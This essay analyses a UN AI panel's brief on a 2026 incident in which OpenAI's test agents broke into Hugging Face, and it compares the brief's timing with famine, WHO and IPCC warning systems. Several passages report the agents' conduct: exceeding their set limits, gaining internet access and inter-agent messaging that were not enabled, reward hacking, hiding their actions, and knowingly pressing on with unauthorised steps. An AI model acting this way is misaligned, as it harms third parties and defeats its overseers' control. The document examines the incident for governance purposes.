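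## The UN panel's brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was training and testing the agents, which went beyond the limits the company had set. No human directed the individual steps. On 21 September the UN panel published a thematic brief on the incident. The climate, biodiversity and ozone panels seem never to have published a finding so soon after news of a sudden danger. But the brief came after several others had already given the warning, and it is closer to a quick assessment than to an alert.

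### Sixty-two days

Most of the dates come from the companies. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face made the breach public on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had caused the breach. Fuller accounts came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on Redwood's website a day later.

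| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices some of the agents' activity | About 115 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 67 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 62 |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives more details at the Black Hat security conference | 47 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their full accounts | 26 |
| 21 September | The panel publishes its brief | 0 |

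The panel does not seem to have said when it started work. The brief took 62 days if its members began when OpenAI came forward, or 26 if they waited for the detailed evidence. Either figure is short for an assessment panel. The preliminary report took 120 days, and the ozone panel needed about six months to confirm the CFC-11 emissions.

Other organisations responded even faster than the panel. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor of AI incidents, and an AI system wrote its entry on the breach, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*. The entry does not mention OpenAI, so it probably dates from the few days between the two companies' disclosures. Governments can learn from such a monitor that something has happened, but not much about what it means. Three researchers completed the METR and Redwood analysis in six days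 of work spread over July and August, according to Platformer. They had inside information from OpenAI, which the panel apparently did not have.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI timed its brief for diplomats. Its press release says the panel is publishing the brief "as world leaders gather in New York" for the General Assembly's High-Level Week. This probably won the brief more readers, but it makes the 62 days harder to interpret. The panel may have finished the text sooner and delayed a warning to suit the calendar. Otherwise, its members were working to a deadline set by the meeting, and there may be no such deadline after the next incident.

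### How the panel made the brief

Much less is public about who wrote the brief. The panel named no drafters in its press release and did not say how many members endorsed the text. It quoted two members, Bengio and Qinghua Lu, whom it introduced as an expert in AI engineering and AI safety. The two have written an article together for *IEEE Software*, "AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later", which *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) cites. They are the most likely to have led the work, but this is a guess.

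The panel has not said whether every member gave the brief a go or no-go, as each did for the preliminary report. The brief attributes its findings to "the Panel", which suggests that all 40 members stood behind them. But a reader can't tell whether all 40 agreed to the text or a small group wrote it and nobody objected in time.

The secretariat's role in the brief is also unclear. According to the press release, it provides logistical, administrative and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel" but does not direct the panel's scientific work. Substantive support could mean anything from checking references to drafting sections. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, and the office's staff handled press enquiries about the brief. The panel mentions no outside reviewers in the press release.

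The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not investigate the incident itself, because its mandate limits it to existing research. Its web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists the sources as disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel also built on its preliminary report. It therefore read "existing research" broadly enough to include a company's account of its own failure. This matters for any future alert because the resolution had left that point open.

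The panel saved time by using existing material, but this made its brief only as complete as its sources. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the agents' activity had begun in May. Before their analysis came out, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* that METR would answer a specific set of questions and would not look for every root cause. The most striking numbers in the coverage come from that week. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), which reprints a UN News story, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files "during the period examined". Greenblatt gives the same number of agents for that week.

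The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates at the same web address, with earlier versions listed below. It did not explain why it skipped the editing, but High-Level Week is the obvious reason. Small slips suggest hurry, though they don't affect the science. One sentence by Lu appears twice in the press release, and the web page gives two slightly different titles for the brief. Whether the panel has since revised the brief matters more. At the end of September its page still offered only the 21 September version, which *Safe AI Evaluation*, a paper from November, also cites.

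The label also omits who has approved the text, which is what a cautious reader most needs to know. "Unedited" means that nobody has polished the language. In the design that Morse and colleagues proposed in 2025, "preliminary draft" would have meant that only one working group had approved the text, which would help a minister decide how much weight to give it.

### What the panel found

In the brief, loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. The incident partly met this standard, since OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for weeks but could stop them once it understood what they were doing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. The panel accordingly describes the incident as a warning about "one possible route" to loss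 of control.

Summing up the argument in the press release, Bengio said researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow when an AI system had a goal that conflicted with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it to do so. He said all three came together in the summer of 2026 "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The panel draws two lessons from the incident. The immediate one, which it calls the default interpretation, is that basic cybersecurity practices were missing and safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI systems can do. Better engineering could fix that. The second, more serious lesson is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The brief explains this through reward hacking, in which a system earns its training rewards in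 a way its developers did not intend, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that assigns the rewards. If the second lesson is right, a company could fix every security hole the incident exposed and still have agents that look for new ones.

OpenAI's evidence partly supports the more serious lesson. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model behind the incident and found that complex forms of cheating became more common as training went on, and that training then reinforced them. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour.

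The panel concludes that stopping this activity does not show that humans will keep control of more capable agents. In its press release, the panel goes further and says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident is not enough to support that claim. To measure how dangerous the models could be, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. The barrier that failed was the isolation of the test environment, where the panel itself says basic security practice was lacking. The claim in the press release would be easier to defend if it described what could happen as agents improve.

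The brief also discusses risks that cross borders, which a company's own report would be less likely to cover. A failure at one firm can spread to other organisations and countries, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The panel therefore suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as of how companies govern themselves.

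The panel deliberately does not predict a severe loss of control, or estimate how likely one is or when it might occur. It adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It reviews how aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems, for example by reporting incidents and having independent people examine them. It presents these practices as options for decision-makers but recommends none of them, as its mandate requires.

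The UN's own news service dropped some of this care on the day of publication. It reported that the panel "calls for stronger safeguards", although the panel had avoided recommendations. The same story dated the hack of Hugging Face to May through July, whereas OpenAI's timeline puts the break-in itself in July. It also explained misalignment as agents acting "in a similar way to a threat", whereas the panel uses the word for agents pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions. Lu's statement that "we need to adapt existing safeguards" made the headline easier to write. Short public warnings will always pass through summaries like this one, so rules about what the panel may recommend protect it less than its members might hope.

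### Whether the brief was an alert

The brief is plainly a public warning, but it is less clear whether it came quickly enough, and identified a specific enough danger, to count as a risk alert.

The UN panel's brief appeared 26 days after the detailed evidence and 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The first interval is a matter of weeks, but the second, at nearly nine weeks, only loosely fits that description. Both are long when an agent can break into another company's systems in a few days.

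The brief also does not point to a danger that was present when it came out on 21 September. By then the incident had been over for two months, and OpenAI had taken the main model out of use. The remaining danger was more general: more capable agents might escape control in the same way. In its own account of the failure on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, would "soon" reach comparable abilities. "Soon" is vague, but the panel gave governments no indication of timing at all.

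Like the older panels, the UN panel was not the first to warn of a new danger. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both disclosed the incident in July. The Institute for Security and Technology had already compared it with a list of loss-of-control indicators, such as an AI system acquiring resources without permission. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" in August, and the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, described it on 1 September as an early example of AI that had "gone rogue". The panel checked and explained the warning, and put it in front of every government at once with the authority of a body that the General Assembly had appointed. This was useful, and similar to what the ozone panel did for CFC-11, but about three times as fast.

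A warning from the panel in late July would probably have stressed security at the expense of training and needed a substantial correction a month later. In July, OpenAI described an incident during one evaluation, with models "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. It did not mention that agents had been leaving each other messages since May, or that training itself might have encouraged them. Those details came out in August, and the panel's more serious lesson depends on them.

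A one-page notice in late July could still have been worth publishing. By 28 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had reached the internet from an environment without direct access to it and had broken into another company. Other laboratories running similar tests could have used a notice that gave those facts and stated clearly what nobody yet knew. The panel's system of numbered versions would have suited it, with a first version in July, a second after the August reports, and a final text in time for High-Level Week. The laboratories presumably read OpenAI's announcement themselves, so governments without AI companies or testing institutes would have gained more from the notice.

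### Misalignment or corporate misbehaviour

The most detailed criticism of the brief came on 6 October in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). The three thought the brief was wrong, although their own AI Policy Lab at Umeå University had asked the UN in 2025 for a panel that could issue rapid response briefings. Virginia Dignum also sat on the expert group that recommended creating the panel.

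They ask why the panel chose this incident over others and why it treated the incident as a problem of AI agents. In their view, the incident was a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent, and by presenting it as a new class of risk, the panel set aside the question of who built the system and what their incentives were. Some security specialists tend to agree. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, points out that the agents' techniques were largely familiar from attacks by human hackers. But it also calls the incident the first known case in which a model apparently carried out a cyberattack from start to finish on its own. An expert named Saxe told Scientific American that people would come to see the incident as "an inflection point in AI safety", though he also thought that better planning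 could have limited the breach.

The panel's choice of case seems defensible because the incident was real, it crossed from one company to another, and unusually good evidence about it was public. But the panel has not explained how it picks its subjects. OpenAI did not have to publish so much, and a panel that writes about the best-documented incident will also tend to write about the most open company. Companies may notice this pattern and disclose less.

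Tucker and colleagues criticize the framing more strongly. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak. They object to wording such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is software that OpenAI ran on its own network) because they think it shifts blame from the company to the model. They also say that what agents write about their reasoning is only plausible text, given the training data and the input, and that nobody should read intentions into it.

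The panel anticipated this objection. It wrote in a note in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, do not imply humanlike minds, and refer to behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices". The note may be a response to *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, a July piece in Tech Policy Press, which complained that official definitions of AI have gradually left out developers. But the panel departs from the note elsewhere in the brief, where it compares the agents' reasoning to "motivated reasoning" in psychology and says that agents "willingly took the risk" of earning no reward for the sake of the group. The press release has the same fault, since its sentence about basic cybersecurity practices does not mention who neglected them.

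The evidence does not fully support either side. OpenAI's figures favour the critics in one respect. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI chose to give agents apparently impossible tasks with no acceptable way to give up. But "exactly what it was built to do" is too strong, because OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of these settings, and the agents found ways to get both. "Logical shortcut" is also an odd description of what they did. Some agents noted that their actions were probably unauthorised and went on anyway. Many kept going after they already had the answer they needed, because they misunderstood how the test would score them, and gained nothing by it.

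One can accept all of this without deciding whether agents have intentions. A company's training choices can produce a model that works around restrictions, and the company is then responsible for a model with a technical defect. Company responsibility and technical failure are closer to two halves of one account, though Tucker and colleagues treat them as rival descriptions. The brief contains both but gives far more space to the technical half.

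Their third objection is that the panel offers technical fixes where it should have looked to liability, meaning a company's legal duty to pay for harm it causes. The brief does describe civil liability as an established way to put some of the costs of unsafe activity on those responsible, and mentions that insurers could encourage safer behaviour. It then lists difficulties, such as proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one firm. Tucker and colleagues reply that liability for corporate misbehaviour is already reason enough to act, without relying on catastrophic scenarios that scientists dispute.

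They are right that holding a company to account for breaking into another does not require a theory of human extinction. It is less clear that liability would do much about the danger that worries the panel. The damage here was small. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models, and according to Recorded Future the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. Compensation on that scale would hardly trouble a company of OpenAI's size, and the panel says that a single firm could not cover the losses that would. Still, the panel's press release praised incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards but did not mention liability or anything else from the brief's discussion of the law.

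### Interests and transparency

The critics' last objection is that the panel is opaque. Five researchers from the same lab had made this case in July in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They asked the panel to publish its deliberation records and its method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and handling disagreement. They also wanted each member's interests made public, a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on when members must step aside, funding that governments could not tie to particular outputs, and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat.

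Other scientific bodies handle conflicts of interest in different ways. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. IPCC members declare their interests confidentially, and a standing committee reviews them. The rule at the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is weaker in practice than it sounds. According to the panel's FAQ, members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, but the panel doesn't say there who reads the disclosures or what happens next. The panel has no plenary to set such rules, so its members have to write their own.

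The gap became a news story four days after the brief. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI developer, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The reported ties don't prove that any donor shaped the brief, and the panel publicly criticized OpenAI, which would be surprising if it were beholden to the company. A suspicious reader could answer that a brief that dwells on the model's power and says less about the company's conduct still flatters OpenAI, and Tucker and colleagues argue that this kind of story hypes the models. The panel could have addressed the suspicion by providing a page of declarations, which it had been asked for in July.

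Research interests are at stake as well as funding. The July article observed that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research agendas of some of its most prominent members, though it said their integrity was not in doubt. Bengio, the brief's main public voice, has worked on loss of control for years. That experience made him an informed choice, but a government could reasonably ask whether a panel led by someone else would have picked this incident and interpreted it the same way, and nothing the panel has published would help answer that.

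The panel doesn't seem to have replied to the October criticism. The brief has also drawn little scientific response. *Safe AI Evaluation* cites it and proposes that teams share and reuse thoroughly checked safety controls, a theme close to Lu's remarks about assuring whole systems. But the paper also cites two works that Lu co-wrote, so it may come from people close to her and is weak evidence of wider uptake.

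### What more time would have changed

The objections from Tucker and colleagues on the choice of case, the framing and liability are about what the facts mean and what the panel should have stressed. None is about speed, and none identifies a factual error in the account of the incident. Another six months would not have settled these disagreements. The same researchers had made similar complaints about the preliminary report, which the panel spent four months on.

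Haste probably weakened the brief. The panel relied on an analysis that covered a single week and had been public for less than a month, so other researchers had little time to test it. An editor or outside reviewer could have caught the mismatch between the note on language and the language itself, as well as the sentence about safeguarding "unravelling". A lawyer and a security engineer could each have read the draft in an afternoon, and their comments might have addressed much of what critics wrote two weeks later.

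Time pressure does not explain the complaints about transparency. The panel could have used two lines of the brief to list its drafters and say how many members approved the text, and it could have published declarations of interest at any time since March. The September brief drew on weeks of published evidence, and readers could check its claims against OpenAI's and METR's own reports. Disclosure will matter more if the panel warns of something that others have not yet documented, because readers will have only the names and interests of the people behind the warning to judge it by.

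## Whether experts can agree on a warning in days

The UN panel has not explained how its 40 members agreed on the September brief, so the 62 days it took are poor evidence of how long agreement takes. Two other international systems provide better evidence, because their experts judge ongoing emergencies. One classifies hunger crises, and the other advises the World Health Organization (WHO) on epidemics. In both, experts have published a useful warning within days, before they could agree on the strongest label available.

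### The Gaza famine alert

UN agencies and international charities run the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which has no connection with the IPCC. Its analysts place areas on a scale from 1 (minimal hunger) to 5 (famine). An area is in famine when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or malnutrition combined with disease. Fournier-Tombs pointed to this scale when she looked for ways to track AI risk.

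Few crises meet the definition of famine. The IPC (2024) counted four confirmed famines in 15 years and acknowledges that "many people will have died by the time a famine is declared". Analysts can therefore make weaker statements sooner.

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Risk of famine | A realistic chance of famine if conditions turn out worse than expected, even though famine is not the most likely outcome |
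| Alert | The latest data show a rapid deterioration; the IPC classifies no area and gives no number of people affected |
| Famine with reasonable evidence | Clear evidence that two of the three thresholds have been reached, and a judgement that the third probably has been |
| Famine with solid evidence | Clear and compelling evidence on all three |

Independent experts must review any classification of famine before the IPC confirms it. The review usually takes two to three weeks, according to *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024) from FEWS NET, a famine-warning network funded by the US government. An alert does not include a classification, so it can go out without a review.

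In May 2025 the IPC found a risk of famine throughout the Gaza Strip. On 29 July it issued an alert, *Worst-case scenario of Famine unfolding in the Gaza Strip* (2025), using data up to 25 July. Food consumption had passed the famine threshold in most of the territory, and child malnutrition had passed it in Gaza City. The IPC also reported more deaths from hunger, but did not claim that they had reached the threshold. For Gaza City, that was the only judgement missing under the "reasonable evidence" standard. The IPC wrote that the worst case was "currently playing out", but explained that an alert is not a finding of famine.

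The IPC could issue the alert four days after the last data because it claimed less in the alert. It also called for a ceasefire and large-scale aid, but the UN panel's mandate would not let the panel make such calls.

The finding of famine took longer. Analysts from several agencies worked on the new data from 30 July to 4 August but could not agree on how to classify North Gaza and Gaza Governorate, the district that includes Gaza City. Under the IPC's rules, a breakdown in consensus triggers a review, so its support unit called in the review committee the same day. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) had four established experts and two new members, with two IPC officials as co-chairs. By 15 August it had concluded, on reasonable evidence, that there was famine in Gaza Governorate. The IPC published the result on 22 August, 24 days after the alert and 18 days after the analysts failed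 to agree.

The way the IPC handled its deadlock may matter more to the UN panel than the dates. The UN panel's members negotiated their first report until all of them could sign it. The IPC's analysts stopped after six days and passed the question they couldn't settle, which was mainly about deaths, to a small committee of specialists. The committee also had the study period extended to 15 August to include data that had arrived after the analysts finished.

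Even so, the committee left North Gaza unclassified. It judged conditions there to be similar to those in Gaza Governorate or worse, but had too little evidence about the people still living there. A strict standard of evidence can leave out the places that are hardest to reach. The alert did not have this gap because it did not classify areas.

The IPC also had advantages that an AI panel would lack. This was the committee's fifth review of Gaza, and the May analysis gave it a baseline. Most importantly, the experts already agreed on what a famine is, so they only had to decide whether the data showed one. AI has no such accepted threshold for loss of control or a dangerous cyberattack. The UN panel could try to agree on thresholds before it needs them, perhaps starting from published lists of indicators like the one the Institute for Security and Technology used in July.

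### When a government rejects the evidence

In the IPC system, national governments usually head the technical group that analyses their country's data. Nicholas Haan, a member of the Famine Review Committee, told Reuters that government involvement could be the system's greatest strength because it helps countries solve their own problems. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former US aid official, said it can unintentionally give one side in a war a veto over a finding of famine.

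Sudan's military-led government came close to using such a veto. In 2024 it delayed a famine finding for Zamzam, a large camp for displaced people, by months, according to Reuters' *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (2024). In October it temporarily stopped the national analysis. When the group resumed work, it did not acknowledge famine and left out key malnutrition data, according to review committee findings reported in Reuters' *Global hunger monitor says famine in war-torn Sudan is spreading*.

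On 23 December 2024, Sudan's agriculture minister suspended the country's participation in the IPC, a day before the IPC was due to report that famine had spread to five areas. In a letter, the minister accused the IPC of unreliable reports that undermined Sudan's "sovereignty and dignity". He also objected that it lacked recent malnutrition and harvest data and could not collect data properly in rebel-held areas. The IPC published the report as planned. The foreign ministry then rejected it and complained that the IPC should have consulted a government team first, according to JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN* (2024).

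The IPC has continued to issue alerts on Sudan since the country's withdrawal. On 12 October 2026 it warned of a growing risk of famine in parts of Darfur and Kordofan (allAfrica's *IPC Sudan Food Insecurity and Malnutrition Alert* (2026)). But governments can do lasting damage in other ways. Ethiopia's government stopped working with the IPC after a 2021 finding it disliked. In Myanmar, the IPC removed an assessment from its website because it feared for the safety of researchers.

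On the day the Gaza famine finding came out, Israeli officials said the experts had relied on partial sources, many of them affiliated with Hamas, and had ignored Israeli data on aid deliveries, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN-backed food security group declares famine in Gaza for first time* (2025). The foreign ministry also accused the IPC of lowering the malnutrition threshold from 30%. The IPC's rules already contained an alternative test with a lower cut-off, based on children's arm circumference, for places where teams cannot weigh and measure children. Five days later, Israel demanded a retraction and threatened to take "evidence" of misconduct to the IPC's donors, Al-Monitor's *Israel demands UN-backed monitor retract Gaza famine report* (2025) reported.

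The threat to go to the donors was serious because pressure from a funder had worked eight months earlier. In December 2024 FEWS NET published a warning of famine in northern Gaza. The US ambassador to Israel called its data outdated, mainly because nobody knew how many of the 65,000 to 75,000 people in the area had left. FEWS NET had written that its conclusion would hold even if only 10,000 remained. AP's *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning* reports that FEWS NET withdrew the warning after its funder, the US aid agency USAID, asked it to. USAID said it had raised its doubts before publication and that FEWS NET had not resolved them.

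The UN panel is partly protected from this because governments have no seat in its drafting, so none can delay a text from the inside as Sudan did. It is more vulnerable on funding because it depends on voluntary contributions. An angry government could also find plenty to criticise in a quick warning, which would almost inevitably rest on partial data. The IPC's experience suggests that the panel should expect a dispute and state in the warning which facts could change the conclusion, as FEWS NET did with its population figure.

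### Three meetings in January 2020

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, the WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". A committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, but the Director-General makes the decision.

The committee first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020, by teleconference, for four and a half hours. Members "expressed divergent views" (WHO, 2020), and the committee advised that the outbreak did not yet qualify as an emergency. The next day, after China had announced new containment measures in Wuhan, they met for just over three hours and were still divided. On 30 January they met for five hours and agreed that the outbreak met the criteria (WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020)). The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency that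 day. The three meetings took less than 13 hours in total, over nine days.

The evidence changed a great deal between 23 and 30 January. China's reported totals rose from 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths to 7,711 cases and 170 deaths. Wider testing probably caused part of the fourteenfold rise in cases. Another 83 people had fallen ill in 18 other countries, and the virus had passed from person to person in three of them.

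The first disagreement was largely about the label. The members agreed that the situation was urgent and that the virus was spreading between people, but several thought it too early to declare an emergency because the choice was a "restrictive and binary" yes or no. On both dates, the committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. When governments amended the regulations in 2024, they instead added a level above the existing one, a "pandemic emergency".

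Although divided, the committee warned governments on 23 January to expect more exported cases in any country and to prepare to detect, isolate and trace them. Tedros told reporters the same day that this was an emergency in China, though not yet a global one (Scoop's *Coronavirus* (2020)). A government that read the whole advice could start preparing a week earlier than one that waited for the declaration. It is hard to know how many governments did read it, and the main news was that the WHO had not declared an emergency.

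The committee also found time at the start for a conflict-of-interest check. WHO staff asked every member present and reported the result in the published statement. The UN panel has not made public any such check for its texts.

### Letting a chair decide

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of AI, already publishes updates between its annual editions. It grew out of the review that the British government commissioned in 2023, which Pouget and colleagues wanted to keep as the quicker of two. Its first full edition came out in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published a first "Key Update" on AI's capabilities and their risks on 15 October. A second, on managing risks and on technical safeguards, followed 41 days later, on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety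 Report released* (2025).

The report's leaders explained the change in the Transformer article *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In January, models trained to reason step by step before answering were new and their implications were uncertain, but by October millions of people used them every day.

The Key Updates are not alerts, since neither responded to a particular incident and the first appeared more than eight months after the edition it updated. Like the UN panel, they make no specific policy recommendations (International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025)). They are useful here mainly because one person signs off on them. More than 100 experts take part, and over 30 countries and international organisations back the report, but its chair, Bengio, has final responsibility for the text. An expert who objects can try to persuade him, but the objection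 need not delay publication.

The WHO uses a similar arrangement, since Tedros did not need the committee's agreement to act. Bengio has no such authority on the UN panel, but the panel could give its co-chairs some without changing its mandate. For example, it could let them publish an urgent brief after giving all 40 members a day to comment, and print any dissent at the end. That would be close to its practice for the annual report.

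The disadvantage is that fewer people would have endorsed the warning. Critics already suspect that the panel's emphasis on loss of control reflects Bengio's research interests, and a text that he and Ressa could publish on their own would give them more reason to think so. The panel's members come from 37 countries, and much of its authority comes from their agreement. So it seems sensible to let the co-chairs decide when to publish but require at least a majority of members to support the brief's content.

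### How probable a danger has to be

Experts need to agree on less to issue a warning than to issue a finding, because they only have to agree that the warning is worth giving. As before, it is worth giving when the probability of danger, *p*, exceeds *C* / (*C* + *H*), where *C* is the harm a false alarm would do and *H* is the harm a timely warning would prevent.

| Harm prevented, compared with the cost of a false alarm | Warn once the probability exceeds |
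|---|---|
| 99 times as large | 1% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Half as large | 67% |

If the harm is nine times the cost, the experts should warn whenever *p* is above 10%, so they don't have to agree on its value. If one member puts the danger at 15% and another at 60%, both should vote to warn. They could argue about the difference for months, and perhaps they should for an annual report, but it doesn't affect the decision to warn. They do need to agree roughly on how *H* compares with *C*. That is partly a question of values, but they could discuss it before any incident, when nobody knows whose company or country a warning would embarrass.

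The vocabulary of assessments makes quick warnings harder. The IPCC's fixed scale defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" as at least 90%, and "unlikely" as at most 33%. An expert who waited to warn until a danger was "likely" would be acting as if a false alarm did about twice as much harm as the warning could prevent, which few people would accept for a serious danger.

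Suppose a danger has a probability of 30%, and missing it would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm does harm *C*, the expected loss is 0.3 × 9*C*, or 2.7*C*, if the panel does not warn, and 0.7*C* if it does. Warning therefore reduces the expected loss by a factor of almost four. But the IPCC's scale would label this danger "unlikely", and a minister who read that word would probably disregard it.

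The IPCC designed the scale to tell readers what the evidence supports, not to issue urgent warnings. A 66% minimum is reasonable for a finding that people will rely on for years. The UN panel does not have to adopt the scale, but scientists who have spent their careers learning not to overstate results may apply a similar standard out of habit.

Defenders of assessment panels have a good reply to this criticism, because panels do report improbable outcomes when the stakes are high. In 2010 the IPCC advised its authors that low-probability outcomes can matter greatly if they are large or irreversible. In its 2021 summary on physical science, which governments approved line by line, it wrote that sea level could rise by close to two metres by 2100 under very high emissions, about twice the top of the range it considered likely. It had low confidence in the figure but could not rule it out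 because scientists understand ice sheets too poorly. Similarly, the IPC's "risk of famine" statement describes a bad outcome that has a realistic chance of happening, though by definition a better outcome is more likely.

This answer shows that the language of assessment need not prevent a warning, but it is less reassuring about what happens in practice. The IPCC could describe the extreme rise in sea level because researchers had spent decades modelling ice sheets, and readers could compare it with the central estimate beside it. For a new AI danger there may be no model, no central estimate and only one incident to go on. In the September brief the panel declined to give any probability for a severe loss of control. That was honest, but governments could not tell whether the panel had 1% or 40% in mind. A phrase such as "we think this unlikely, but probable enough to prepare for now"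 would have been more informative, and the members might have agreed on it more easily than on a number.

The simple formula also leaves out the choice to wait. Suppose that a week's delay would show whether the danger is real but would reduce the harm a warning could prevent by a fraction *f*. Warning at once is then better than waiting only if *p* exceeds *C* / (*C* + *fH*). If the harm is nine times the cost and the delay would reduce the preventable harm by a third, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. If the delay would reduce it by only a tenth, the threshold rises to about 53%. On 23 January, the WHO committee's members could not know how much a week's delay would affect the spread of the virus. Their decision to look again after a few days was reasonable if the effect would be small, and quite unreasonable if it would be large.

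False alarms also add up. If a panel warned of every danger that had a 10% probability, nine out of ten warnings would be false alarms, and governments would soon stop listening. Each false alarm would increase the cost *C*, and therefore the threshold. A panel can slow this down by publishing its probabilities, because a 10% estimate isn't wrong just because the danger doesn't occur. But newspapers and ministers will sometimes treat it as a mistake anyway.

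An intermediate level of warning helps with both problems. Suppose a short notice prevents half as much harm as a full alarm but does only a tenth as much damage if it proves wrong, because it makes smaller claims. If the harm is again nine times the damage from a false full alarm, the notice is worth issuing when the probability of harm is above about 2%, and the full alarm becomes the better choice only above about 17%. Between those two figures, a body without the notice must choose between a full alarm and silence, both of which are worse. The WHO committee was asking for something like this notice, and the IPC already had one in its alert. The UN panel could create its own, since it is free to decide what a thematic brief looks like.

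### The cost of being wrong

The best-known mistake by an assessment panel got through years of drafting and reviews by outside experts and governments, so haste was not the cause. In the second volume of its 2007 report, the IPCC wrote that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035, and perhaps sooner, was "very high". Raloff quotes the passage, one paragraph in a 938-page volume, in *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error*.

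Part of the paragraph also appeared in the volume's technical summary, and the mistake went uncorrected for almost three years. On 20 January 2010 the IPCC (2010) acknowledged that the estimate was "poorly substantiated" and that it had not properly applied its standards of evidence. It expressed regret but did not mention 2035 or give a corrected date. It defended the broader conclusion as "robust", saying that glaciers and snow cover would shrink faster during the century and reduce water supplies.

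In March 2010, after the error in the glacier passage, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC works. In August, its committee judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that the authors had not dealt adequately with reviewers' comments on the glacier passage. It also found that some authors in the same volume had expressed high confidence in statements with little supporting evidence. It criticised the IPCC's slow response to reports of errors, and recommended a conflict-of-interest policy and a stronger role for the editors who check how authors handle comments. In 2011, the IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a written procedure for correcting errors.

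Opponents of quick warnings can fairly point out that a single bad paragraph brought the IPCC months of hostile attention, even though the rest of the report held up. An alert is little more than a paragraph, so one mistake could discredit all of it. The UN panel has also had less than a year to build a reputation, while the IPCC had had two decades.

But the case also weakens the argument that a long review keeps a panel safe, because reviewers had queried the passage and it was still published. It made a strong claim from a weak source, which someone could have discovered in an hour by asking where the date came from. In a five-page alert, reviewers can spend an hour on every claim. The claim was also overconfident. If the panel had written that some reports suggested very rapid melting but that it could not confirm them, it would have had much less to retract.

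How soon a panel corrects a mistake probably matters as much as how often it makes one. The WHO committee gave divided advice on 23 January, offered to meet again within about ten days, and did so after seven. The IPC promised a new analysis without delay in its Gaza alert, and the analysts started the next day. Readers knew that both texts were provisional and that someone was already checking them. The UN panel promised updates to its September brief but gave no date for the first one.

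## Whether the panel would learn of a danger in time, and who would act on its warning

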